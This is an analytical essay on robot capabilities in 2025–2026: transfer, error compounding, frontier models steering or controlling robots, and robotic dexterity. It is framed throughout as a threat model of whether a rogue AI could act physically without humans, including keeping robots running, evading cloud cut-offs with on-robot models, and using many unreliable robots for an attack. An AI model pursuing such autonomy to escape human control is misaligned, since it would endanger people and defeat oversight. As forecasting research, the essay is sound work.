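The benefit of pretraining was clearest in unfamiliar conditions. The fine-tuned models did significantly better than the single-task models on three of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, and on ten of the 16 under changed conditions. In each set of conditions, the fine-tuned model did significantly worse on one task. In one of these cases, where the task was to turn a cup upside down, the robot did not leave its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

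The researchers also tried long tasks that were not in the pretraining data, such as slicing an apple or fitting a rotor to a bicycle. Fine-tuned and single-task models both rarely finished the hardest of these, but the fine-tuned models got significantly further on four of the five real-world tasks. In setting a breakfast table, a fine-tuned model trained on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task model trained on all of them. The single-task model never completed the task. In simulation, fine-tuned models needed less than 30% of the data to match single-task models.

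The researchers chose difficult tasks, aiming for success about half the time, so these success rates do not show how reliable robots are in general. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was no better overall than the single-task models and did worse in some of the real-world tests, although an error in how the researchers scaled its training data may have contributed. In 2025, an AI that needed a robot to do an unusual job would still have needed some demonstrations, though fewer than before.

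### New homes, new tasks and new robots

*Transfer* means performing well on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Rivière and Denain call it the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot doing one practised task in one setting. In the videos of the key task, for example, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Poor transfer matters less in a factory designed for robots than in a home or on a building site. A rogue AI might be able to arrange its own premises to suit its robots, but not places it had just taken over.

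Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on robots in three homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets, and they made consistent progress in every home. The scores gave credit for parts of a task, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that the robot finished the job eight times out of ten. With four dishes, for example, the robot earned a point for picking up each one and another for placing it in the sink, so moving two of the four earned half marks.

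The same researchers varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104, and performance in unfamiliar rooms generally improved as the number rose. With 104 places, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test rooms. That result is much better evidence of transfer than a video of a robot succeeding. Data from other kinds of robot also helped, and web data helped with unfamiliar types of object.

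Some of the remaining failures had physical causes, such as unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were hard for the robot to open. Others came from limits on what the model could see or remember. The robot's arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

Physical Intelligence published its next major test of transfer, *π0.7*, in April 2026, after Epoch's assessment. The paper describes a larger model, with four billion parameters in its language model and 860 million in its action expert, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Its training examples are labeled with how quickly and how well the robot did the task. Developers usually leave out clumsy attempts so that the model does not copy them,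 but the labels let them train on these attempts and then ask the model for fast, high-quality work.

The company tested π0.7 on folding T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had recorded folding only on smaller robots. The model had to use different movements because of the arms' size and position. It succeeded as often as human operators who had an average of 375 hours of practice at controlling robots but were trying the task on those arms for the first time.

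The robot had more trouble with an air fryer. When the researchers told it to load a sweet potato, it made several false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the coaching to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks, and the robot could do the job without a coach, even though nobody had recorded new movements. The task was not entirely new to the model, because a search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related recordings from a public dataset.

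A rogue AI could give the spoken instructions itself, so if a robot can learn a new job from coaching, the AI would not need a person to demonstrate the job by teleoperation. A test on one partly familiar appliance is not enough to show that coaching would work for repairing a generator. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reports that the researchers describe "early signs" of generalisation. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, would not predict when such a system might be ready for real-world use.

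π0.7 also matched separate models that Physical Intelligence had trained for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. In those tests the company measured speed relative to its own earlier models, so the results do not show how much of the gap with human workers has closed.

### From research to products

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence added a form of memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes, which addresses one of the weaknesses of π0.5. In October, the company began to offer its latest models through a test version of a cloud service, which lets customers upload data, fine-tune a model and use it to control their own robots.

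A cloud provider can cut off a rogue AI's access, but a model that runs on the robot itself could keep working. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported that Multiverse Computing had shrunk π0.5 by 60%. The smaller versions run on a robot computer with eight gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the original. Multiverse says they also score higher on three public benchmarks.

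Companies do not always keep using the robots they announce. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the page saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

Amazon has since introduced FAR-1, a robotics model that takes more than one kind of input. In Amazon's own evaluations, it outperformed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026). Better vision should help a robot find and identify objects, but these visual results don't measure how often it would pick them up without dropping them.

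### Why published success rates differ so much

Robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as reported in Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026). But Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, and DYNA's robot folded 99.4% of its napkins correctly. These figures are compatible because a robot can be excellent at one practised job and fail at most of the others in a house.

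A single model's score also depends on the test. The original π0.5 made steady progress in its developers' home tests, which covered a few tasks similar to those in the training data and gave credit for partial success. On a benchmark called MolmoSpaces, it scored 20.5%, and one of Multiverse's smaller versions scored 30.8%.

Independent testing could help explain such differences, but it is expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that testers need either large simulations or real robots, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that RoboArena, a shared testing service, reduces the cost by comparing models in pairs and rating them the way chess players are rated. These ratings show which model is better, but not whether either is good enough to run unsupervised. RoboArena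 also relies on volunteers to judge the models, and some teams often failed to complete the evaluations assigned to them.

### How small errors add up

Even a robot that rarely makes mistakes can be unreliable over a long task. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the whole task, then the chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. With 95% success per step, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 99%, it is about 90%. The difference is much greater for longer tasks:

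| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Many mistakes do not ruin a task, because the robot can try again. If it notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its failures, the effective success rate for each step is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, this gives 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. A robot that repairs four out of five mistakes finishes the ten-step task about 90% of the time instead of 60%, even though it makes mistakes just as often. Over 100 steps, its chance of finishing rises from less than 1% to 37%.

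Robots can already recover from some errors. Figure's package sorter occasionally had difficulties but recovered without long interruptions, and a robot from the company SkildAI fixed its mistake after placing earphones wrongly in their case. Physical Intelligence has also used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts, to make robots more robust.

To recover from a mistake, the robot must notice it and still be able to undo it. A robot can pick up a dropped towel, but it cannot undo a smashed plate or a burnt meal. The calculation also assumes that the chance of recovery is the same everywhere, but a robot that fails to open an unfamiliar cabinet may fail in the same way on every attempt. Recovery is therefore likely to be worst where the robot's skills transfer poorly.

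A robot's reliability over a long task also depends on whether each step requires the previous one to have succeeded. DYNA's robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. At a success rate of 99.4%, it would have folded about five of them badly, and its chance of folding all of them correctly would have been only about 0.6%. It could keep working because a badly folded napkin does not prevent it from folding the next one.

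### What this means for an AI without human help

An attack might not need reliable robots. If ten robots each had a 10% chance of reaching a target, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would get there would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A rogue AI could therefore do serious harm with robots that businesses would consider too unreliable to use. But the failures might not be independent, because robots running the same model could all get stuck at the same kind of door.

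Keeping machinery running is much more demanding. A maintenance robot that works 20 hours a day and attempts a step every 30 seconds would attempt 2,400 steps a day. If 99% of them succeeded, including those where the robot fixed its own mistakes, 24 failures a day would remain unresolved. At 99.9% there would be two or three a day, and at 99.99% about one every four days. Some of these failures would be harmless, but others might leave the robot stuck or damage the equipment it maintains.

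Companies currently deal with such failures by calling a person. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked full shifts in offices and on campuses, says many unusual cases required teleoperation. A capable AI might be able to take over the remote operator's job, since that involves looking through the robot's cameras and choosing what it does next. But the AI would need a second robot nearby to free a jammed wheel or lift a fallen robot, and that second robot would have to handle a situation that the first could not.

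## Whether a general AI model could operate robots itself

A rogue AI would probably be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and not a model built for robots. It could take over a remote operator's job in four ways:

- *Steering:* the AI chooses what to do next, and another model or controller moves the joints.
- *Programming:* the AI writes a program that controls the robot.
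- *Training:* the AI trains a new robot model for the job.
- *Direct control:* the AI looks at the camera images and chooses each movement itself.

### Steering a robot through another model

The frontier models of 2025 struggled to steer even a simple robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could deliver butter with a small wheeled robot. The study was done for Andon Labs, which later opened the AI-run shop. The robot's own software handled the motors, mapped the rooms and avoided obstacles. The models only had to pick commands, such as driving forward, taking a photograph or going to a point on the map. Three people used the same commands through a web page and completed 95% of the tasks on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%.

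Many of the failures involved space or people. When a route was too long for a single command, the models picked points on a straight line to the destination, ignoring the walls in between. One model turned back and forth to get a better look at a bag until it lost track of its position. Every model failed when the recipient had moved and the robot had to notice and ask where they were.

Newer models could steer a robot dog through simple courses by July 2026. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on several kinds of robot for Anthropic. In eleven simulated navigation tasks, the model set the dog's speed and direction while a pretrained controller moved its legs. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. Every model did better when the researchers told it which way the robot was facing, so losing track of direction was a large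 part of the problem. With a real robot dog, no model managed a full loop of an office corridor. One walked the dog into a rubbish bin straight ahead of it, and another sent the dog charging at a glass door because it saw its target reflected in the glass.

To handle objects, the AI can steer a vision-language-action model. Berman and colleagues let frontier models accept, change or replace the movements proposed by one such model, MolmoAct. On 40 familiar tasks, every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the frontier models overrode good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, the strongest frontier models sometimes succeeded.

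OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, may be a better supervisor. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested it in sets of 60 simulated trials. Astra succeeded in 54 on its own and in 58 when it corrected movements proposed by a vision-language-action model, but the difference could be chance. When Astra could choose at each step whether to hand control to that model, it succeeded in only 35, because it handed over most of the work, including parts that the other model did badly.

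### Writing control programs

A program can react much faster than a large model, which takes longer to respond. But the AI first has to work out how to connect to the robot and read its sensors. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much Claude helped people with this. In August 2025, eight employees with little robotics experience spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball, in two randomly chosen teams of four. The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half the time. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team gave up on the easiest way to connect after reading incorrect information online. With only two teams, the experiment is too small to show how large the benefit usually is.

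Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could not do the tasks alone. In a follow-up of the same name, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

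The model still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it did not correct the dog's movements well enough when the ball went off course. The tasks also did not require the model to control the dog's joints.

For a rogue AI, the ability to connect to unfamiliar hardware in minutes may matter more than the failure with the ball. Companies are also making such connections easier. In August 2026, Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a framework for connecting AI to laboratory and factory equipment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*).

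Programs that control a robot's joints directly are harder to write. In tests by Berman and colleagues, several models wrote programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, but no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up by any method. Models also depend on tools people have prepared. *CaP-X* (2026) compared 12 models at writing programs to handle objects, and the models did worse as researchers removed building blocks that people had designed.

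### Training a robot model for the job

If an AI cannot write a good walking program, it can use reinforcement learning to train a model to walk. It has to set up a simulated robot, decide which results to reward and run the training. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,156 simulated robot tasks, includes a football match in which an AI agent controlled every joint of two humanoids.

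When the agents had a graphics processor and training software, they trained a model in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches, all with trained models. Without these tools, they wrote walking programs by hand and won none of 20 matches. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a trained model and lost 3–13 with a handwritten program. The extra computing power may not explain the whole difference, because the better-equipped agents also had an example of how to train a model.

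These agents could practise in copies of the match. An AI preparing to work in a real building would need a close simulation of it, or real robots to practise with. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes ENPIRE, a system that uses real robots. Coding agents reset the scene, let the robot try, check the result and revise the program or model. This practice can only go as fast as the robot moves, and it is hard to repeat if a failed attempt breaks something.

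### Controlling the robot directly

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) describes direct control, in which the model writes each command as numbers in text, receives camera images of the result and then writes the next command. This is too slow for a robot that has to balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second. The models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first, so they would have to be 200 to 400 times faster. Models mostly failed to control the joints even when the researchers paused the simulation to give them time to reason, so speed is not the only obstacle.

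A robot arm bolted to a table can wait for its next command. A model usually chooses a position for the gripper, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. In July, the models that Berman and colleagues tested completed between 0 and 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks this way.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave GPT-6 Astra 50 attempts at each of 42 simulated robot tasks. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 specialised robot models on the test's public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, using the same controls as Astra, succeeded in 0.9%. The comparison with the specialised models was not quite equal, because the general models also received a written description of each task and its scoring. Zhang and colleagues did not train Astra to control robots, but OpenAI may have included robot data in its original training.

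Astra was much better at understanding tasks than at precise movements. It sorted objects according to a written description in 30% of attempts, while no specialised model reached 1%. But it never managed to insert tubes, which the best specialised model did in 59% of attempts. The researchers stopped tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged the hardware.

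Other frontier models show the same pattern. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them, including Astra. The four models scored 86% to 99% on following instructions, but only 39% to 47% on general manipulation, where the leading specialised models scored 63% to 66%.

### Why direct control fails

Wu and colleagues argue that Astra's success depends mostly on judging where things are. Its success rate rose from 65% to 83% when they gave it sharper images, and fell from 65% to 30% when they removed the camera on the robot's wrist. When a grasp failed, the gripper missed by about as much as Astra had misjudged the object's position. With the best settings, Astra completed 83% of 120 simulated tasks and 15 of 20 trials on a real robot. This is far above its 22.5% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so a single success rate is weak evidence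 of a model's ability unless the tasks and controls are known.

More precise work also seems to require something else. Wang and colleagues tested Astra on 391 hard tasks and varied the help it received. In their tests, a reset returns the scene to an earlier state so that the AI can try again.

| Help for Astra | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Robot's own sensors only | 28% |
| Exact state of every object | 45% |
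| Unlimited resets | 53% |
| Both | 68% |

Resets helped Astra more than exact information about where everything was, particularly with steps that needed a tight fit or an exact path. Poor spatial judgement is therefore probably not the whole problem. Astra had failed at such a step in 91 tasks. On a second attempt, it solved 19% of these tasks without help, 21% when given the exact state of every object, and 36% when given resets. It seems to find some movements only by trial and error, which is a serious handicap in the real world, where it cannot undo a broken part.

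Moving scenes are harder still. On 54 tasks where timing mattered, Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused for it to think and 17 when the simulation kept running. Wang and colleagues left out easier tasks, so these rates are probably lower than they would be for everyday work.

### How quickly direct control is improving

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine frontier models on a pair of real robot arms. The models had 20 attempts at each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, and could make at most 40 movements per attempt. The best models scored between 45% and 48%, with credit for partial progress, but they rarely finished a task. The stronger models usually identified the right next step but ran out of movements or made a mistake they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

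Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. This trend cannot last long on the same test, because one more doubling would raise the top score from 48% to about 97%. Progress might also slow once most of the remaining failures involve difficult movements. In 180 attempts at standing up two bottles, the models got one bottle upright six times and never both.

Direct control can also be expensive. At its fastest setting, Astra completed 54 subtasks (such as putting one object in a safe) an hour at $4.51 each, or about $245 an hour. That is roughly ten times what a well-paid American labourer earns. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost only about $5 an hour, but completed about 14 subtasks in the same time. A rogue AI on stolen servers would not pay these prices, but controlling robots would still leave it with less computing power for other uses.

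### Whether better general models lead to better robots

Amelia Michael (2026) argued in an August essay that progress in robotics was only weakly connected to progress in frontier models. Robot models use language models to understand instructions and recognise objects, but small language models are good enough for this. Once a robot can find a cup, a better language model does not necessarily help the robot pick it up. Robotics companies therefore improve their systems mostly by collecting more robot data, and a new frontier model makes little immediate difference to them.

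Michael thinks this could change once frontier models become capable enough. They might control robots themselves, most likely by making the larger decisions and leaving quick movements to other models. They might also help researchers train much better robot models, by building more realistic simulations, working out robot movements from existing videos or inventing new training methods. None of this would necessarily require much new data from real robots. Forecasts that assume robots will improve only as fast as companies collect such data could therefore be far too slow.

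The essay appeared shortly before the tests of GPT-6 Astra, which partly support it. Astra, a general model, outscored 40 specialised models within weeks of its release. The connection is therefore no longer weak for slow work with robotic arms, though the tests show that it remains weak for precise or fast movements. They also provide little evidence about whether frontier models can improve the training of robot models, which might matter more in the long run.

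Isola (2026) points out in *Robot-Use Agents* that such an ability could spread quickly. Engineers usually adapt a specialised model to each type of robot, but a general model in the cloud could operate many types if their software let it read the sensors and send commands. A software update could therefore give intelligence to a robot that had none. Isola notes that hackers might exploit the same connection.

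### From remote work to operating machines

Another argument is that people already fly drones, drive cranes and perform surgery remotely, through cameras and controls, so an AI that could do all remote work would by definition be able to do these jobs. Even if remote work is defined to exclude them, the rest requires spatial reasoning, predicting physical events and learning on the job. An AI with those skills should be able to learn to operate a machine, much as a person can become passable in hours and proficient in months.

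Fast, delicate movements are the hardest case for this argument, but the AI could train a small, quick model to make them. Many hand movements last only a second or two, so robots or simulations could practise them an enormous number of times.

The objection is that people who learn to drive a crane already have fast reflexes and a lifetime of experience handling objects. A model that has learned mostly from text and images may be able to describe how to fit a pipe without knowing how hard to push. It might need large amounts of robot data to learn this, as Michael also considers possible. The models of 2026 cannot yet do all remote work, so their failures do not refute the argument, but they do show that a model can understand a task without being able to perform it.

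The evidence on how these models learn is mixed. Zhang and colleagues showed Astra a demonstration of each task with the objects in a different arrangement. This would usually help a person, but Astra's success rate fell from 23% without a demonstration to 18% with one that included images and 13% with one that was only text. Astra could sometimes adapt while it worked, however. When the researchers reversed the directions of its commands without explaining the change, it still picked up the right object in four of eight attempts.

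If the argument from remote work is right, future models that improve at computer work should also improve at precise physical tasks, even without more robot data in their training. If the objection is right, they will get better at deciding what to do, but their success rate at fitting parts together will stay low until they learn from much more robot data.

A good test would give a general model and a group of people the same unfamiliar robot, with the same cameras and controls and a few hours to practise. Butter-Bench made a similar comparison with a wheeled robot, but this test would need tight fits and moving objects, no resets, and a machine that keeps running while its operator thinks. The test would let the model write programs or train smaller models, as a rogue AI could. The model's developer would have to disclose how much robot data it had learned from. The objection would be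 wrong if the model matched the people with little or no such data. It would be right, at least for that generation of models, if the model fell far behind and caught up only after training on thousands of demonstrations. If the people failed too, the problem would probably be the robot or its controls, and the result would not be evidence for either view.

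## Hands, touch and fine manipulation

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, teams struggled to make robots hammer nails into a board. The robots sometimes failed even when a team member wearing control gloves directed every movement, according to Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026). At the same event, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford, explained that a robot can sprint or do a backflip by following a planned path, which sets the turning force at each joint for every millisecond. Hammering is harder to plan this way because the hammer can shift in the robot's grip and the nail can bend.

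### What makes objects hard to handle

The *degrees of freedom* of a mechanism are the independent ways it can move. A loose object has six, because it can move along three axes and turn around three. A gripper with two parallel fingers has one, opening and closing. It can hold a key but cannot turn it within its grip without help from the arm, a second gripper or a table. A hand with jointed fingers could roll the key between them, but the software would have to coordinate many joints at once.

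The hand must also press hard enough to stop the object slipping, but not so hard that it breaks. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of an object of mass *m*, each with force *N*. If μ is the coefficient of friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the fingers can hold the object only if

2μ*N* ≥ *mg*.

To hold a 300-gram glass between two fingers with a coefficient of friction of 0.5, a robot has to press with at least 2.9 newtons per finger, about the weight of the glass. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each finger needs 7.4 newtons. A robot that cannot tell whether an object is wet has to use the larger force every time. That force would be fine for a glass but might crush a paper cup.

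People solve this problem by feeling the first tiny slip and tightening their grip. *Tactile sensing* gives a robot similar information by measuring where an object touches the hand, how hard it presses and whether it is slipping. Cameras often miss these details because the fingers hide the points of contact. If the robot is reaching behind a panel, its cameras may not see the object at all.

Small errors in position can also produce large forces. A simple controller pushes harder the further the hand is from its target, like a spring. If the target is 3 millimetres inside a solid surface and the arm's stiffness is 10 newtons per millimetre, the hand presses with 30 newtons, which could bend the pins of a connector. With *force control*, the robot adjusts its movements to keep the force near a chosen level. One method is to make the arm behave like a softer spring. At 0.5 newtons per millimetre,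 the same error produces 1.5 newtons, and the robot can slide a plug gently across a socket until it drops in. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) reported that the Beijing games included a cable-connection contest to test this skill together with vision and alignment.

Soft materials are also difficult for robots to handle. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid plug, but a cable or a plastic bag can take countless shapes, and it changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

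### How robot hands compare with human hands

A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom, and some robot hands have as many as 27. But *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) finds that no robot hand comes close to the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one robotic fingertip, but none has made the sensors tough enough for heavy use.

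Factories mostly avoid the problem by using simpler devices. The two-finger gripper dates from the 1960s and is still the most common robot hand, and many warehouse robots lift packages with suction cups. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that nobody had made jointed fingers that had enough force and lasted long enough for real industrial use.

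| | Human hand | Two-finger gripper | Jointed robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | About 24 | Usually 1 | Up to 27 |
| Force | Can swing a hammer or hold an egg | Can be strong, but often holds tools poorly | Too weak for most industrial work |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | Often none | Thousands of sensors in some fingertips |
| Working life | Decades, with self-repair | Long enough for factories | Too short for most industrial work |

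It is hard to combine strength with many joints because a hand has little room for motors. Many designers therefore put the motors in the forearm and connect them to the fingers with cables, which work like tendons. If a cable pulls with tension *T* at a distance *r* from the axis of a joint, and the fingertip is a distance *L* from that axis, the fingertip presses with force

*F* = *Tr*/*L*.

With a tension of 200 newtons, *r* = 1 centimetre and *L* = 8 centimetres, the force is 25 newtons. A stronger motor in the forearm can increase this without making the finger thicker.

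In 2008, the roboticist Benjie Holson worked on a robot that had a cable-driven hand with 22 degrees of freedom on one arm and a large two-finger gripper on the other. He found that the hand was very hard to control and that its cables were hard to keep at the right tension, and he used the gripper for most tasks (Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*). The hand of Tesla's Optimus humanoid also uses cables and has 22 degrees of freedom.

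Newman links to an article in which another roboticist judged that the newest robot hands were the first to roughly equal human hands in dexterity and sensing, though not in strength, robustness or ease of manufacture. Those weaknesses matter a great deal for a robot that has to work without people, as Timothy B. Lee argues in a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). He says a robot is of little economic use if a motor wears out after a week and the whole machine has to go back to the factory, whereas a cut finger heals.

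### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, because their makers are collecting the wrong data. He was responding mainly to Figure and Tesla, which planned to train their robots on videos of people doing tasks. Other developers rely on teleoperation, but the operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches.

Human manual skill depends heavily on sensation. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other nerve endings measure the stretch of muscles and the pull on tendons.

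To show what happens without touch, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round and takes about four times as long.

Developers hope robots can learn dexterity from large amounts of data, as models learned to recognise speech, label images and write text. Brooks replies that engineers in those fields already knew how to record the information people use. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech, and speech recognition systems build on their methods. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A video of someone tightening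 a screw shows how the fingers move, but not how hard they press or what the person feels when the thread catches, and more such videos would not supply that information.

Brooks also doubts that the models are learning the right skill. Many learn to turn the current sensor readings directly into the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away and calls the idea that humanoids will match human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

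The match videos support a weaker conclusion than this, because the woman did light the match with numb fingertips, though much more slowly. But she could still feel forces in her muscles and in the rest of her hand, and she had learned to handle matches with normal fingers. A robot trained only on video has neither advantage. Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers making them when humanoids will soon take over the work.

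Some researchers are trying to collect the missing data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some resistance at the joints, while touch sensors in the robot hand record each contact. The companies Generalist and Sunday Robotics also collect data from wearable devices, according to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*. If these devices can record force and touch cheaply, Brooks's objection will apply only to companies that keep relying on video.

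### Doing skilled work with crude hands

Robots may not need to use their hands the way Brooks says people do. Teleoperation is one way to test this. If a person can do a task through a robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's body is good enough for that task, and a robot that fails at it alone needs better software. Operators have done a wide range of household and tabletop tasks with grippers much simpler than a human hand. An AI that controlled robots as well as these operators do could perform the same tasks without better hands.

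Few of those recordings involve heavy tools or large forces, and the nail-hammering contest shows that operators fail at some tasks too. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the gloves may be at fault rather than the robot's hands. Cotra and Lee disagree about how much the body matters. Cotra thinks software is more likely to be the main limit, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks current robots also have much worse bodies than people do for handling objects.

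People with prosthetic or numb hands show that an intelligent operator can do a great deal with a limited hand. A split-hook prosthesis has two rigid fingers that the wearer opens by pulling on a cable, and people who use one can farm, weld and work in construction. The wearer feels some of the pull on the cable but has no sense of touch in the hook. People with permanently numb fingers also learn to guide their hands by sight. However, all these people have a human brain and body, and many of them learned about objects through touch before they lost it.

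Machines can also do some work without a hand. Liu says tools are especially difficult for robots to use because the gripper touches only a small area of the handle, which makes it hard to apply force. A factory can instead bolt the tool directly to the robot's arm. Automatic screwdrivers, which have no fingers, already detect a badly started screw from its resistance to turning. But a fixed tool makes the robot less versatile, because a robot with a welding torch attached to its arm has to change tools before it can open a door.

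Engineers can also redesign the equipment by adding pins that guide two parts into place, using connectors that a machine can push together, or building a device from modules that slide out. A robot can then replace a whole module, and another machine can repair the old one on a workbench with good light and plenty of room. An AI that planned its own factory could include these features from the start, but existing power stations have bolts and cables arranged for human hands.

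### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson, who works with Brooks, created the "Robot Olympics" mentioned earlier. In September 2025, he published 15 challenges that he thought would require new methods. Robots at the time gave their operators almost no sense of force or touch, had poor control of individual fingers and, he guessed, could place objects only to within one to three centimetres. He chose tasks that seemed to need more than this.

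| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of socks | Use a dog waste bag | Peel an orange |
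| Wet work | Wipe a counter | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

The robot had to be general-purpose and work without human control, and it was allowed up to ten times as long as Holson took. Brooks cited the list as examples of things any eight-year-old can do, to argue that robot skills do not generalise.

Less than three months later, Physical Intelligence published videos of its robots doing most of them (*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, 2025). They won gold for the pull door, the key and the greasy pan, and silver for the sock and the dog waste bag. Scientific American put the company's total at 11 of the 15. That figure seems to include an orange that a robot peeled with a metal tool. Holson's rules forbade the tool, and the company did not count the task. Other teams completed two of the remaining tasks. A robot from the research institute IHMC got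 through the door with a round knob in 18 seconds, and one from Sunday Robotics rolled up the socks.

Physical Intelligence's robots had two-finger grippers and no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that the robots seem to judge force by sight, using wrist cameras. When a gripper closes, the camera shows its rubber fingertips and the object bending. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife pressing into the bread. Holson had expected some of these tasks to require force feedback or a hand with many fingers, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

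The robots' average success rate was only about 52%, but they averaged 72% progress through the tasks. For most tasks, the company fine-tuned its model on less than nine hours of new data. It also fine-tuned a model that had been trained on images and text but not on earlier robot data. This second model never completed a task and averaged 9% progress, so the robots must have been using general handling skills from the first model's earlier training.

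These results show that a robot can use a key or spread peanut butter without a sense of touch. They are weaker evidence about whether robots can become dexterous in general, because the company collected new demonstrations for each task. Holson warned that a robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and said that each step towards more general skill seemed to need about ten times as much data.

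Three tasks remained unclaimed, two of them because of the robot's hands. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the dress shirt's sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. The robot had also needed both grippers to turn the key the right way round, which nobody had done with one hand. Better software alone could not have changed the gripper's width or number of fingers.

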